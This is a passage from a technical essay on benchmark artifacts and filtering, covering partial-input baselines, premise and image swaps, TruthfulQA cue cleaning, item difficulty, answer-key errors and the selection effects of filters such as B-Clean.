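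A cruder edit, which needs no rewriting or matching, is to swap the premises. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, gave each SNLI hypothesis the premise of another item and kept the original label. A model that ignored premises would score the same as before. BERT lost 36.7 points and three similar models lost between 25.6 and 29.5, so all four clearly used the premise. One of the four still scored about 60% when given only the hypothesis, so usable cues can be present even when a model uses the premise. The swap doesn't show whether the models used those cues as well. The result also depends on the model. A simple word-based classifier lost nothing, and testing it alone might have led to the conclusion that SNLI doesn't require the premise.

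### Cues that appear only in the full item

A partial-input baseline can make models look worse than they are, but it can also miss cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) lists SNLI items labeled contradiction in which a child smiles at the camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. In other items, labeled entailment, the hypothesis is also about a crying boy, but the premise mentions crying too. A model could learn that "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis together mean contradiction, without understanding either sentence. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis could not find this pattern.

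The same thing happened with the argument task. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on items with reversed claims, it scored above chance again. They attribute this to patterns that link words in the claims to words in the warrants. A model can't use such patterns if it sees only one part of an item, so a low partial-input score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of artifacts.

Researchers can run similar tests with images by changing the picture and keeping the question. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) tested 23 benchmarks by pairing each question with the image from another item, and each image with the question from another item, always keeping the original options and answer. They prefer swapping images to blanking them out because a blank image is an unnatural input that models may react to unpredictably. By the majority vote of three models, only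 four of the 23 benchmarks needed both the image and the question. Many benchmarks designed to resist answering from text alone were partly answerable from the image and the options. For example, a picture of two creatures together was enough to choose "symbiotic" from a list of relationships, even with an unrelated question. A blind score can't detect a cue like that because the model is tested without the image.

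In another of their examples, a model asked how many layers the Earth has gave the right answer even when the diagram showed a brain. Madaan and colleagues count this as a failure to combine image and text. But the Earth has the same number of layers whatever the picture shows, so a model that had studied the brain diagram carefully would have good reason to stick to its answer. Because this question can be answered without the image, swapping the image can't establish whether the model would ignore one it needed.

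In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the more informative test, in which the right answer changes with the picture. They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image. Without the image, all their models fell to near chance, so a filter based on blind scores would flag few problems with the benchmark. The researchers then took images that contained the object, used an image model to replace it with something unrelated, and asked the same question, so the right answer was always no. The models still answered yes between 27% of the time (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% of the time (LLaVA-1.5-7B).

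The rest of the scene probably explains many of these answers. A baseball player on a field makes a glove likely, and guessing that there is one is usually right in unedited photographs. Some of the apparent errors may come from the editing, since "yes" is correct if the image model didn't fully remove the object. Blacking out the object had less effect on the answers, perhaps because its outline remained. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes for 96% of the original images, 90% when black covered only the object, and 74% when black covered a box around it.

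Counting changed answers can also miss part of the effect. Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the log-probabilities a model assigned to "yes" and "no". The margin shrank when the researchers hid or replaced the object, even in many cases where the answer stayed the same. The models were using the object, but the rest of the picture was enough to keep "yes" more probable.

### The TruthfulQA audit

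Namjoo and colleagues combine deletion and reversed cues in their cleaning of TruthfulQA. Their classifier uses six features of an answer: its number of negation words, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

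To decide which pair of answers to delete next, they give each pair *i* a score:

*bᵢ* = sum of |*β_f*| × |*Δᵢ,f*| over the features *f* on which the pair fits the overall pattern

Here *Δᵢ,f* is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature *f*, in standard deviations, and *β_f* is the weight the classifier gives that feature. A feature counts only if the difference has the same sign as the average difference across the data set. If the true answer has two negation words and the false one has none, the pair gets a high score. If the counts are reversed, negation adds nothing to the score, and the pair is more likely to stay in the data set and help balance it.

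When 476 of the 790 pairs were left, including 89 that had been deleted and then restored, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. Some subjects lost a much larger share of their pairs than others. Only 1 of the 10 pairs on politics and 6 of the 22 on superstitions remained, compared with all 6 on misinformation.

Namjoo and colleagues then ranked 14 open models on the full set and on the cleaned one, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.915. For random subsets of 476 pairs, the average correlation with the full set was 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.034, and 8% of the subsets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. So the cleaning changed the order more than most random deletions did, but chance could produce a change that large. This is mild evidence that no model depended on the six features far more than the others did. As with the shared-option questions, this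 comparison can't reveal a reliance that all the models share.

For a more direct test, the researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs on common misconceptions with the cues reversed. The false answers were long, hedged and full of negations, and the true ones were short and plain. On whether juice cleanses detox the body, for example, the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The model also wrote 131 pairs on ordinary factual questions, with no instructions about style except to write naturally. A second language model checked the answers, and then the researchers did.

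They used these pairs to test classifiers built on nine language models. The language model turns an answer into a list of numbers and doesn't change during training. A simple classifier then learns from TruthfulQA's answers which numbers go with true statements. For the classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was:

| Training data | Reversed cues | Natural style |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 26.7% | 63.4% |
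| 476 random pairs (average of ten draws) | 24.2% | 63.6% |
| The 476 cleaned pairs | 45.0% | 61.1% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the 26.7% means that this classifier usually chose the false answer when it had the style of a true one. The random subsets show that the improvement after cleaning didn't come from having fewer pairs to learn from. Cleaning removed much of the classifier's tendency to choose by style, but at 45.0% it was still no better than guessing at identifying the true answer on these items.

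After training on the cleaned set, five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the reversed pairs, and the other four showed no significant change. None of the nine changed significantly on the natural pairs. The reversed pairs are somewhat artificial, and an automatic check flagged 40 of the 111 pairs written after a pilot round because the restyling had changed the meaning of the false answer. These flaws matter less here because each comparison is between classifiers tested on the same pairs.

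These results are good evidence that a classifier trained on TruthfulQA's answers learns their style, and that it learns less of that style after cleaning. They don't show that a language model relies on the same cues when asked the questions directly. The classifiers learned from pairs in which the answer with "no" is usually true, and a language model hasn't had that training unless the benchmark was in its training data. It may prefer "no" because it has learned the style of such tests, or because it knows that astronauts can't see the Great Wall from the Moon. To find out which, researchers could ask it each TruthfulQA question twice, once with the negative phrasing on the true answer and once on the false one, and count how often its choice follows the phrasing.

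## Whether the remaining items are harder, mislabelled or about different things

A selection effect can arise because the kept items are harder than the removed ones, have more mistakes in the answer key, or ask about different things. Researchers measure each of these differently.

### How people do on the kept items

If the kept items are simply harder, people should do worse on them too. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, made this comparison with logical reasoning questions, mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, two admission tests for graduate study. They trained five language models on the answer options alone, four times each. A test question counted as easy if at least one model got it right all four times, which a guesser would manage about once in 256 tries. This made 440 of the 1,000 test questions easy and left 560 hard ones. Ten graduate students then answered ten questions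 each. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, options only | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa, whole question | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa, whole question, after extra training on other exam questions | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 57.1 | 67.2 |

Deleting the easy questions lowers RoBERTa's score from 55.6% to 40.0% but raises the students' from 63.0% to 67.2%. The students answered 24 of the 42 easy questions correctly and 39 of the 58 hard ones. With so few answers, the hard questions could be anywhere from about 29 points easier for students than the easy ones to about 9 points harder. Even 9 points would be far less than RoBERTa's 35.5-point gap between easy and hard questions, so difficulty for people can't explain most of that gap.

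The hard questions may still require something that people have and RoBERTa lacked. The extra training raised RoBERTa's score by 14.3 points on the hard questions and by only 3.4 on the easy ones, so it probably struggled partly because it lacked a skill that more training could teach.

Human accuracy on SNLI fell 10 points after filtering, but this does not necessarily mean that the kept items are harder. Le Bras and colleagues did not have people take the filtered test. They calculated accuracy before and after filtering from the five labels that annotators gave each item when the corpus was made. The majority of those labels also decides the official answer, so the figures measure how far annotators agreed with each other. Agreement can fall because an item is difficult, its wording is vague or an annotator was careless. Phang and colleagues saw the same decline in agreement under stronger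 filters.

Human accuracy also depended on the filter. It was 82.3% when the filter used embeddings from the weakest of three models and 77.8% when it used embeddings from the strongest. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 62.6% between the same two filters, a drop of 16.3 points, compared with 4.5 points for people.

*QuALITY* (2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, separates difficulty from bad labelling more cleanly. It excludes questions that had no clear majority answer or that most annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable. It classes a question as hard if most people got it wrong under time pressure, as they did on half the questions. When three new annotators answered without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. The gap among careful readers was therefore only about 8 points, even though the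 questions had been split by how often people got them wrong.

### Estimating difficulty from right and wrong answers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often estimate difficulty from the answers of many models. They can simply count how many models get each item right. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, also takes into account which test-takers got it right. It assumes that

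probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

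The abilities and difficulties aren't known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. An item that able test-takers miss gets a high difficulty, and a test-taker who solves difficult items gets a high ability, so the two sets of estimates depend on each other. The zero point is arbitrary, and a negative difficulty only means that an item is easier than one at zero.

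Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, applied this method to ten language models' answers on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. Other language models, acting as judges, had flagged three flaws:

- Contamination, meaning that the question appears online.
- A shortcut in the answer options.
- Violations of a 19-rule guide to writing exam questions.

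Balepur and colleagues' test for a shortcut is stricter than a partial-input baseline. An item counted as having a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, picked the right option without seeing the question and also guessed the question wrongly. They added the second condition because a model that sees a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine may infer that the question is about recycling and then answer it properly.

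The table compares the average difficulty of flagged and unflagged questions, with each benchmark counting equally:

| Flaw | Flagged | Unflagged | Benchmarks where flagged questions are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | −0.21 | −0.12 | 8 of 12 |
| Shortcut | 0.01 | −0.14 | 11 of 12 |
| Two or more writing errors | −0.06 | −0.42 | 11 of 11 |

The last row leaves out HellaSwag, in which every question had at least two writing errors.

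Contaminated questions were easier on average, but only in four benchmarks. Two of those, HellaSwag and SocialIQA, had almost no contaminated questions, so the finding rests mainly on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Questions with shortcuts were harder in every benchmark except SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, but in three of the others the difference was close to zero. The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, where only about 25 questions had a shortcut. Writing errors made a more consistent difference. On MMLU, 64% of the sampled questions had two or more errors. The ten models averaged 77% on those questions and 83% on the rest, so deleting them would raise the average score by about 4 points.

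Cleaning a benchmark doesn't always lower scores. Ten models averaged 78% on HellaSwag and 84% on GoldenSwag, a version that Chizhov and colleagues made by removing flawed questions.

This doesn't contradict the score drops found with ordinary partial-input filters. Balepur and colleagues also compared questions by whether models could answer them from the options alone, for any reason, and found that the answerable ones were much easier. Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA questions this way, but only 6% had a shortcut in the stricter sense. The other 77% count as unflagged, which helps explain why the unflagged questions look easy. The score can therefore rise or fall after cleaning depending on whether the filter also removes questions that a model answers by working out what the question must have been.

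### Mistakes in the answer key

Filters that keep the items models get wrong also tend to keep mislabelled items. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are mislabelled, and all 50 are among the 200 that a filter keeps. The share of mislabelled items rises from 5% to 25%. A perfect solver would score about 95% on the full benchmark and about 75% on the cleaned subset, a drop of 20 points that involves neither a cue nor a weakness. In general,

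error rate after cleaning = error rate before × (share of mislabelled items kept / share of all items kept)

If only half of the mislabelled items survived, the rate would be 0.05 × (0.5 / 0.2), or 12.5%.

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) developed a way to find such items. As they trained RoBERTa, they recorded the probability it assigned to each item's official label after every pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence in the label, and their standard deviation measures how much the probability varied. When both are low, the probability stayed low throughout training. In one WinoGrande item of this kind, Jason got into a financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed his fortune poorly. The official answer is that Joel managed his poorly.

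To check the idea, they flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained the model. Its confidence in the flipped labels fell. They used these known errors to build a simple detector, which flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI items. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the official labels. They judged 76% of the flagged SNLI items to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. On WinoGrande the figures were 67% and 13%, but the detector flagged only 31 of 40,000 items, so it must have missed most of the bad ones.

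If 76% of all the flagged SNLI items are flawed, that makes about 11,400 flawed items, or 2% of the data. AFLite, the filter that Le Bras and colleagues used, kept 92,000 training items. If it kept all the flawed items, they would make up about 12% of that set. The real share is probably lower, because a cue can also fit a wrong label and lead the filter to remove the item. When Le Bras and colleagues flipped some labels in one of their artificial datasets, AFLite removed most of the flipped points.

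Most hard items are probably not mislabelled, though. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande. It scored 77.9% on ordinary items and 87.2% on the older Winograd problems written by experts, compared with 73.3% and 85.6% after training on a random third. If most of the hard items had wrong labels, training on them would have led to lower scores than training on a random sample.

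Low confidence in a label also often went with disagreement among SNLI's annotators. Careful readers can differ on whether a sentence follows from a caption, so such disagreement isn't always a correctable error. The problem also affects human baselines. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of people answering questions about images, participants agreed with each other on 88% of the questions that both they and strong models got right, but on only 70% of those that only the models got right. Some of these apparent human failures may therefore reflect unclear questions.

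In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 exam-style questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. From this checked set, called MMLU-Redux, they estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question or two correct options. The errors are concentrated in certain subjects, such as virology, where the experts found them in 57% of the questions they checked.

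Removing flawed virology questions raised scores sharply, from 57% to 93% for the largest version of Llama 3.1. If the checked questions are typical of the subject, that model had scored only about 30% on the flawed ones, barely better than guessing among four options. On professional law, however, removing flawed questions hardly changed most scores and slightly lowered some.

Rewriting can add new errors. MMLU-Pro's makers used language models to write extra wrong options for MMLU questions. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 63% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 79% on MMLU. The automatic judges found more than one correct answer in 22% of MMLU-Pro's questions and 10% of MMLU's. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option.

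Researchers can look for such errors before they interpret a low score. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replace the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still reject it, the answer key may be wrong or the question unclear. The flagged questions overlapped with those that MMLU-Redux's experts had marked as flawed. But the edit itself can cause failures, so a person still has to check each flagged question.

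### A different mix of questions

Cleaning can also change what a test is about. Namjoo and colleagues, for example, kept only 1 of TruthfulQA's 10 politics pairs. In *ReClor*, RoBERTa and two similar models did worse on hard questions about strengthening or weakening an argument than on hard questions about its main conclusion. They would score lower on a subset with a larger share of strengthening and weakening questions, even if no individual question had changed.

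Pooling benchmarks can reverse a comparison. Balepur and colleagues found that questions with shortcuts were harder than the rest in 11 of 12 benchmarks, but slightly easier when all the questions were pooled (average difficulty of −0.17 against −0.14). Shortcuts are common in some easy benchmarks, such as PIQA (20% of questions), and rare in some hard ones, such as the school science set QASC (4%). Deleting every question with a shortcut would therefore make the pool slightly harder on average, while making 11 of the 12 benchmarks easier.

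Two sets of hard items from the same source can also differ widely in the errors they test. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests language models that judge other models' answers, and it has two hard subsets. One contains the 245 of 2,092 items that at least one of seven judges got wrong. The other contains items that a language model rewrote to make the better answer less obvious. The error to spot is an invented fact in 62% of the first subset and 28% of the second, and reversed logic in 6.5% of the first and 25% of the second. A judge that is good at catching invented facts but poor at logic would score higher on the first subset.

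Researchers can test whether a change in the mix of item types explains a drop in score. They calculate the model's accuracy on the kept items of each type, then average these figures, weighting each by that type's share of the full benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 700 history questions and 300 maths questions, and a model scores 90% on the history and 60% on the maths, or 81% overall. A filter keeps 100 history questions and 200 maths questions. If the model still scores 90% and 60% on these, its overall score falls to 70%. Reweighting the subject scores to the original mix gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%, so the change of mix explains the whole 11-point drop. If the model instead scores 80% and 50% on the kept questions, its overall score falls to 60%, and reweighting gives 71%. The change of mix then explains 11 points of the 21-point drop, and the other 10 must come from something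 else, such as harder questions within each subject or the loss of cues.

The same calculation works for the mix of right answers, such as the share of contradictions in SNLI, or for bands of difficulty. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) applied it to difficulty. They sorted pictures from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, by how often a group of earlier models had misclassified them. They then built a harder dataset in which half the pictures were a random sample and half were the hardest of the rest. An image classifier trained on part of this dataset scored 69.1% on the remainder. By reweighting five bands of difficulty to their original shares, they estimated that the classifier would score 76.4% on ordinary pictures, and it actually scored 76.7%.

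The method works only if each band contains the same kinds of pictures as before. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also built a harder version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, in which the hardest pictures were spread evenly over the types of clothing. This changed the mix of clothing within the bands. For one classifier, the estimated score was 78.8% and the actual score was 75.0%. Reweighting also needs enough kept items in each group. In the cleaned TruthfulQA, one politics pair would have to represent ten.

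### Items that are hard because they lack a cue

Those who trust the lower score can reply that some of the remaining items are hard for models because the items lack a cue. If so, attributing the drop to harder items rather than model weakness assumes the answer to the question.

Model B from the first made-up example shows how adjusting for difficulty can go wrong. It scores 90% on the 600 items with a helpful cue and 60% on the other 400, and the cue causes the whole difference. Suppose cleaning removes all but 100 of the items with the cue. B scores 66% on the remaining 500 items, down 12 points from 78%. If researchers estimate difficulty from models that use the same cue, the items with the cue will look easy and the others hard. Reweighting the easy and hard items to their original shares gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78%. Difficulty then seems to explain the entire drop, even though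 B's reliance on the cue caused it.

Item response theory has the same problem when all the test-takers are models. It can account for differences in ability between models, but if they all use the cue, it will rate the items with the cue as easy. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues' estimates are still useful for predicting a model's score on the original mix, but they can't show why some pictures were harder than others.

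Difficulty measured on people can help because people may not use the same cues as models. If people found B's two groups of items equally hard, weights based on their scores would leave B at 66%, and the 12-point drop would still need another explanation. The students' results in *ReClor* are useful for this reason. But students also guess from the wording of answer options, so researchers would need to check that the human scores weren't inflated too.

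Sometimes a feature that helps a model also makes an item easier for people. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) sets aside questions that simple systems could solve from the question's first two words, and questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question. The systems' scores fell sharply on the remaining questions in almost all the datasets examined. Similar wording gives systems a shortcut, but it also helps people find the answer. The paper concludes that researchers may have overestimated the systems, but it advises against making a new test from the remaining questions because that could introduce new biases.

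People and models also find different things difficult. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people tended to be most accurate on the types of question where models were least accurate, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models did comparatively badly at counting objects and reading text in images. The questions were written to make models fail, so this pattern may not be typical. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) sorts exam questions by how difficult a nationwide group of people found them, and models' accuracy differs by at least 25 points between its difficulty levels. In *HumanVQA*, at least 85% of participants correctly answered each of 518 questions, and only two of these were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models.

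If people do equally well on the removed and kept items, the kept items are probably not ambiguous, mislabelled or harder in general. They may still be harder for a particular model for reasons other than the cue, and editing the cue tests this more directly. A useful human comparison needs far more answers than the 100 in *ReClor*. With about 700 answers for each set of items, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 5 points.

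## Whether the filter selects against the models it scores

A filter that deletes the questions a model answers correctly also deletes some it got right by guessing. If researchers then score the same model on the remaining questions, its score can fall even if the benchmark had no artifacts and those questions are no harder for anyone else. This is a selection effect, so a drop is evidence of a weakness only if it is larger than the filter alone would produce.

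### Ten points lost without an artifact

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about images, each with five options. The correct answers are spread evenly across A to E, and the wording gives no clue to them. A model can work out the answer from the image on half of the questions. On the other half it always picks C, as it does on every question when it is given no image.

With the images, the model gets the 500 questions it can answer from them and a fifth of the other 500 by picking C, so it scores 60%. Without the images, it picks C every time and gets 200 questions right, including 100 it could also answer from the images. Removing those 200 questions leaves 800, of which the model can answer 400 from the images. On the other 400 it still picks C, which is now always wrong, so its score falls to 50%.

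The identity from the first section gives a drop of 0.2 × (100 − 50), or 10 points. The artifact effect is zero because there was no cue to rely on.

The 10 points come from the floor that guessing normally provides. On the full benchmark, a model that sees nothing still scores 20%. On the cleaned subset, a model that sees nothing and always picks C scores zero. If *s* is the share of questions on which the model sees the answer, then

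full score = *s* + (1 − *s*) / 5

cleaned score = *s*

The cleaned score of 50% is a fair estimate of how often this model gets the answer without guessing. But the usual correction for guessing, (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80, gives the same 50% without deleting anything. It would be a mistake to treat the fall from 60% to 50% as a sign that the model relies on cues, or to compare the 50% with the 20% chance level, which no longer applies.

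If the model instead guesses afresh each time, its success without the images doesn't affect its later guesses. The filter again removes 200 questions, 100 that the model can answer from the image and 100 that it can't. With the images, the model gets 120 of these right, or 60%. It also gets 60% of the kept questions right (400 from the image and 80 by guessing), so its score doesn't drop. A model that repeats its blind guess half the time would score in between, at 55%. Researchers can measure how often a real model repeats itself by comparing its answers to the same question with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues use this comparison to look for answers that did not draw on the image.

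The same kind of filter can inflate the score of a model that wasn't used in the filtering. Suppose four models see equally well and each score 60% on the full benchmark, but when they guess, they favour A, B, C and D respectively. The filter removes every question that any of the first three answers correctly blind, leaving only questions with the answer D or E. The first three models each score 50% on these, while the fourth scores 75% because D is now right half the time. Real models guess less regularly, but Phang and colleagues found that nearly all models fell in the rankings when the filter used their own base model.

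Li proves that a filter model can never gain from its own vote if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Suppose a filter keeps the questions that fewer than half of eight models solve. One model's answer then matters only when exactly three of the other seven solved the question. The filter removes the question if the model also solved it and keeps it otherwise. Compared with using an outside model in its place, including the model can therefore only remove questions it solved and add questions it failed. If it would score 60 out of 100 on the questions kept with the outside model, its own vote might replace five questions it solved with five it failed, lowering its score to 55.

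The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. Li drew panels at random from stored results for BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. A panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's filtering rule, it lost 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

### High scores without the image

The problem is worst for B-Clean, a filter that removes every question that any model under test answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues designed it after finding that models often behave as if they had received an image when they hadn't. When they asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any, the models on average described the missing picture with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, asked for the number on a licence plate, gave one and added that it was a Texas plate. Asadi and colleagues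 call such descriptions mirages.

They then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80% of their full scores on average. The average for each benchmark ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These ratios overstate how much models can answer from the text alone, because they include lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its score. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it also kept 71%. The questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20% on average. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the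 ratio to 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from the training set of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its base model was older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions beforehand.

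Like the hypothesis-only results on SNLI, this result shows that the benchmark contains usable patterns. It doesn't show that the leading models rely on them when they have the X-ray. The comparison with the radiologists is also uneven, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind.

The wording of a blind test also affects the result. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks tested this way. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when told to guess, but they haven't tested the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, a filter that used the guessing prompt would have removed fewer questions.

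Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind scores on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions. This suggests the model learned something about these benchmarks in training.

### What B-Clean removes

B-Clean tests each candidate model on the whole benchmark without images, removes every question that any model got right, and scores all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. Asadi and colleagues applied the filter to three benchmarks with three candidate models. They skipped an optional step that also removes questions a specially trained text-only model can answer. In the table, arrows point from the score on the full benchmark to the score on the kept questions.

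| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Score from guessing | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Blind scores of the three models | 32–45% | 38–49% | 45–50% |
| Questions kept | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Expected if blind successes were independent | 219 | 354 | 251 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
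| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, or 37 correct answers out of 240, where random guessing would give about 48. Luck could just about explain the difference, but so could the filter, which kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrong without the image. If it repeats some of those answers when it has the image, it will do worse than chance on the questions where the image doesn't help.

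GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly on the full benchmark, including 37 of the questions that were kept. That leaves 604 correct answers on the 802 removed questions, or 75%. The drop in its score equals the share of questions removed times the difference in accuracy between the removed and kept questions, which is 0.77 × (75.3 − 15.4), or 46 points.

Lucky guesses can't account for all of that. In the five-option example, the drop is (1 − *s*) / 5, so it can't exceed 20 points. GPT-5.1 also got 456 MicroVQA questions right without the image, while pure guessing would give about 208. The text must have helped, whether through cues in the options, knowledge of biology or memory of questions that had leaked into the training data. Asadi and colleagues mention all these possibilities, and B-Clean can't distinguish between them.

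But the published counts show that the cleaned scores can't be taken as a measure of vision either. Of the 641 questions GPT-5.1 got right with the image, it had also got at most 456 right blind, without the image. So it got at least 185 right only with the image. If the filter had removed only the questions GPT-5.1 got right blind, 586 would have been left, and it would have scored at least 185 out of 586, or 32%. Its score fell to 15.4% because the filter also removed 346 questions that GPT-5.1 had missed blind but one of the Gemini models had got right.

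B-Clean thus discarded at least 148 of the questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly only with the image, four times the 37 it kept. The same subtraction gives at least 382 such questions for Gemini-3-Pro, and the filter kept about 56 of them. Some of these answers may have changed by luck and not because of the image. Still, if the filter had removed only the questions that Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly without the image, the model would have scored at least 54%, compared with its published score of 23.2% on the cleaned set.

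The number of questions kept suggests why this happened. If some MicroVQA questions contained clues to their answers and the rest didn't, the three models should mostly have answered the same ones correctly without the image. With complete overlap, 574 questions would have remained, the number that the best model missed without the image. If the models' successes were unrelated, 219 would have remained. The actual number was 240, so their successes overlapped little more than they would have by chance.

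One explanation is that the text lets a model rule out an option or two on most questions, after which it guesses. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) report in *MicroVQA* that GPT-4o could eliminate many wrong options in a first version of their questions because general biology excluded them or because they were too vague. The researchers rewrote the questions to prevent this, but later models may still be able to eliminate options in the new version. If so, models answered many of the removed questions correctly partly by luck. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks, so more of the blind successes there probably came from questions that were easy for all three models.

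Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest blind score of the three models on MMMU-Pro, so its own correct answers removed the most questions. Yet with the image, it scored 68% on both the removed questions and the kept ones, which is evidence against the idea that such a filter must always lower the scores of the models it is built on. Li's proof does not apply here, because B-Clean removes questions based on blind answers and then scores different answers, the ones given with the image. But the result also does not fit well with the view that the filter exposes reliance on text. Whatever the reason for a blind success, one would expect the model to do better on those questions than on the others when the image is added. With 428 kept questions, the model's true score on them could be 4 points higher or lower, and this is one result out of nine.

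Asadi and colleagues intend the method only for ranking the candidate models against each other. They advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't part of the filtering. They accept that some answerable questions may remain, and they do not claim that models never use images.

The evidence is thin even for that purpose. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that non-visual answers had partly inflated the old rankings, but the new leads are only about 10 questions out of 514 and 5 out of 428. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more striking.

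A lucky guess can make a filter of this kind discard a good question. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) raises the same concern about filters for leaked questions, which may leave a set that doesn't represent the benchmark if they discard clean questions by mistake. Repeated blind tests reduce the problem. Yuan and colleagues used eight tries per question. A model that guesses afresh among five options each time would be right on 20% of questions in a single try, but it would be right in more than half of eight tries on only 1% of questions. Repetition doesn't help with a model that always picks C, unless the order of the options changes between tries.

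### Regression to the mean

B-Clean gives every candidate a blind score of zero on the kept questions, so the gap between scores with and without the image, which helped with VSI-Bench, can't be used here. On a second blind test, the scores would rise above zero. A model that guesses afresh among five options would get about 20% of the kept questions right. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select things because of an extreme measurement, that measurement is partly due to luck, so a new one tends to be closer to the average.

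Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone who wants to match the piles flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. The kept coins then have the same record as the rigged ones, so telling them apart requires more flips.

ImageNet-v2 is a similar case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to check whether progress on ImageNet was real. They picked new images from a large pool so that annotators accepted them at the same rates as the original images. At least ten crowd workers judged each image.

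Recht and colleagues doubted that years of tuning on the old test set explained the drop of 11 to 14 points, because the models' ranking hardly changed and the better models lost slightly less. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that models failed to generalise to them.

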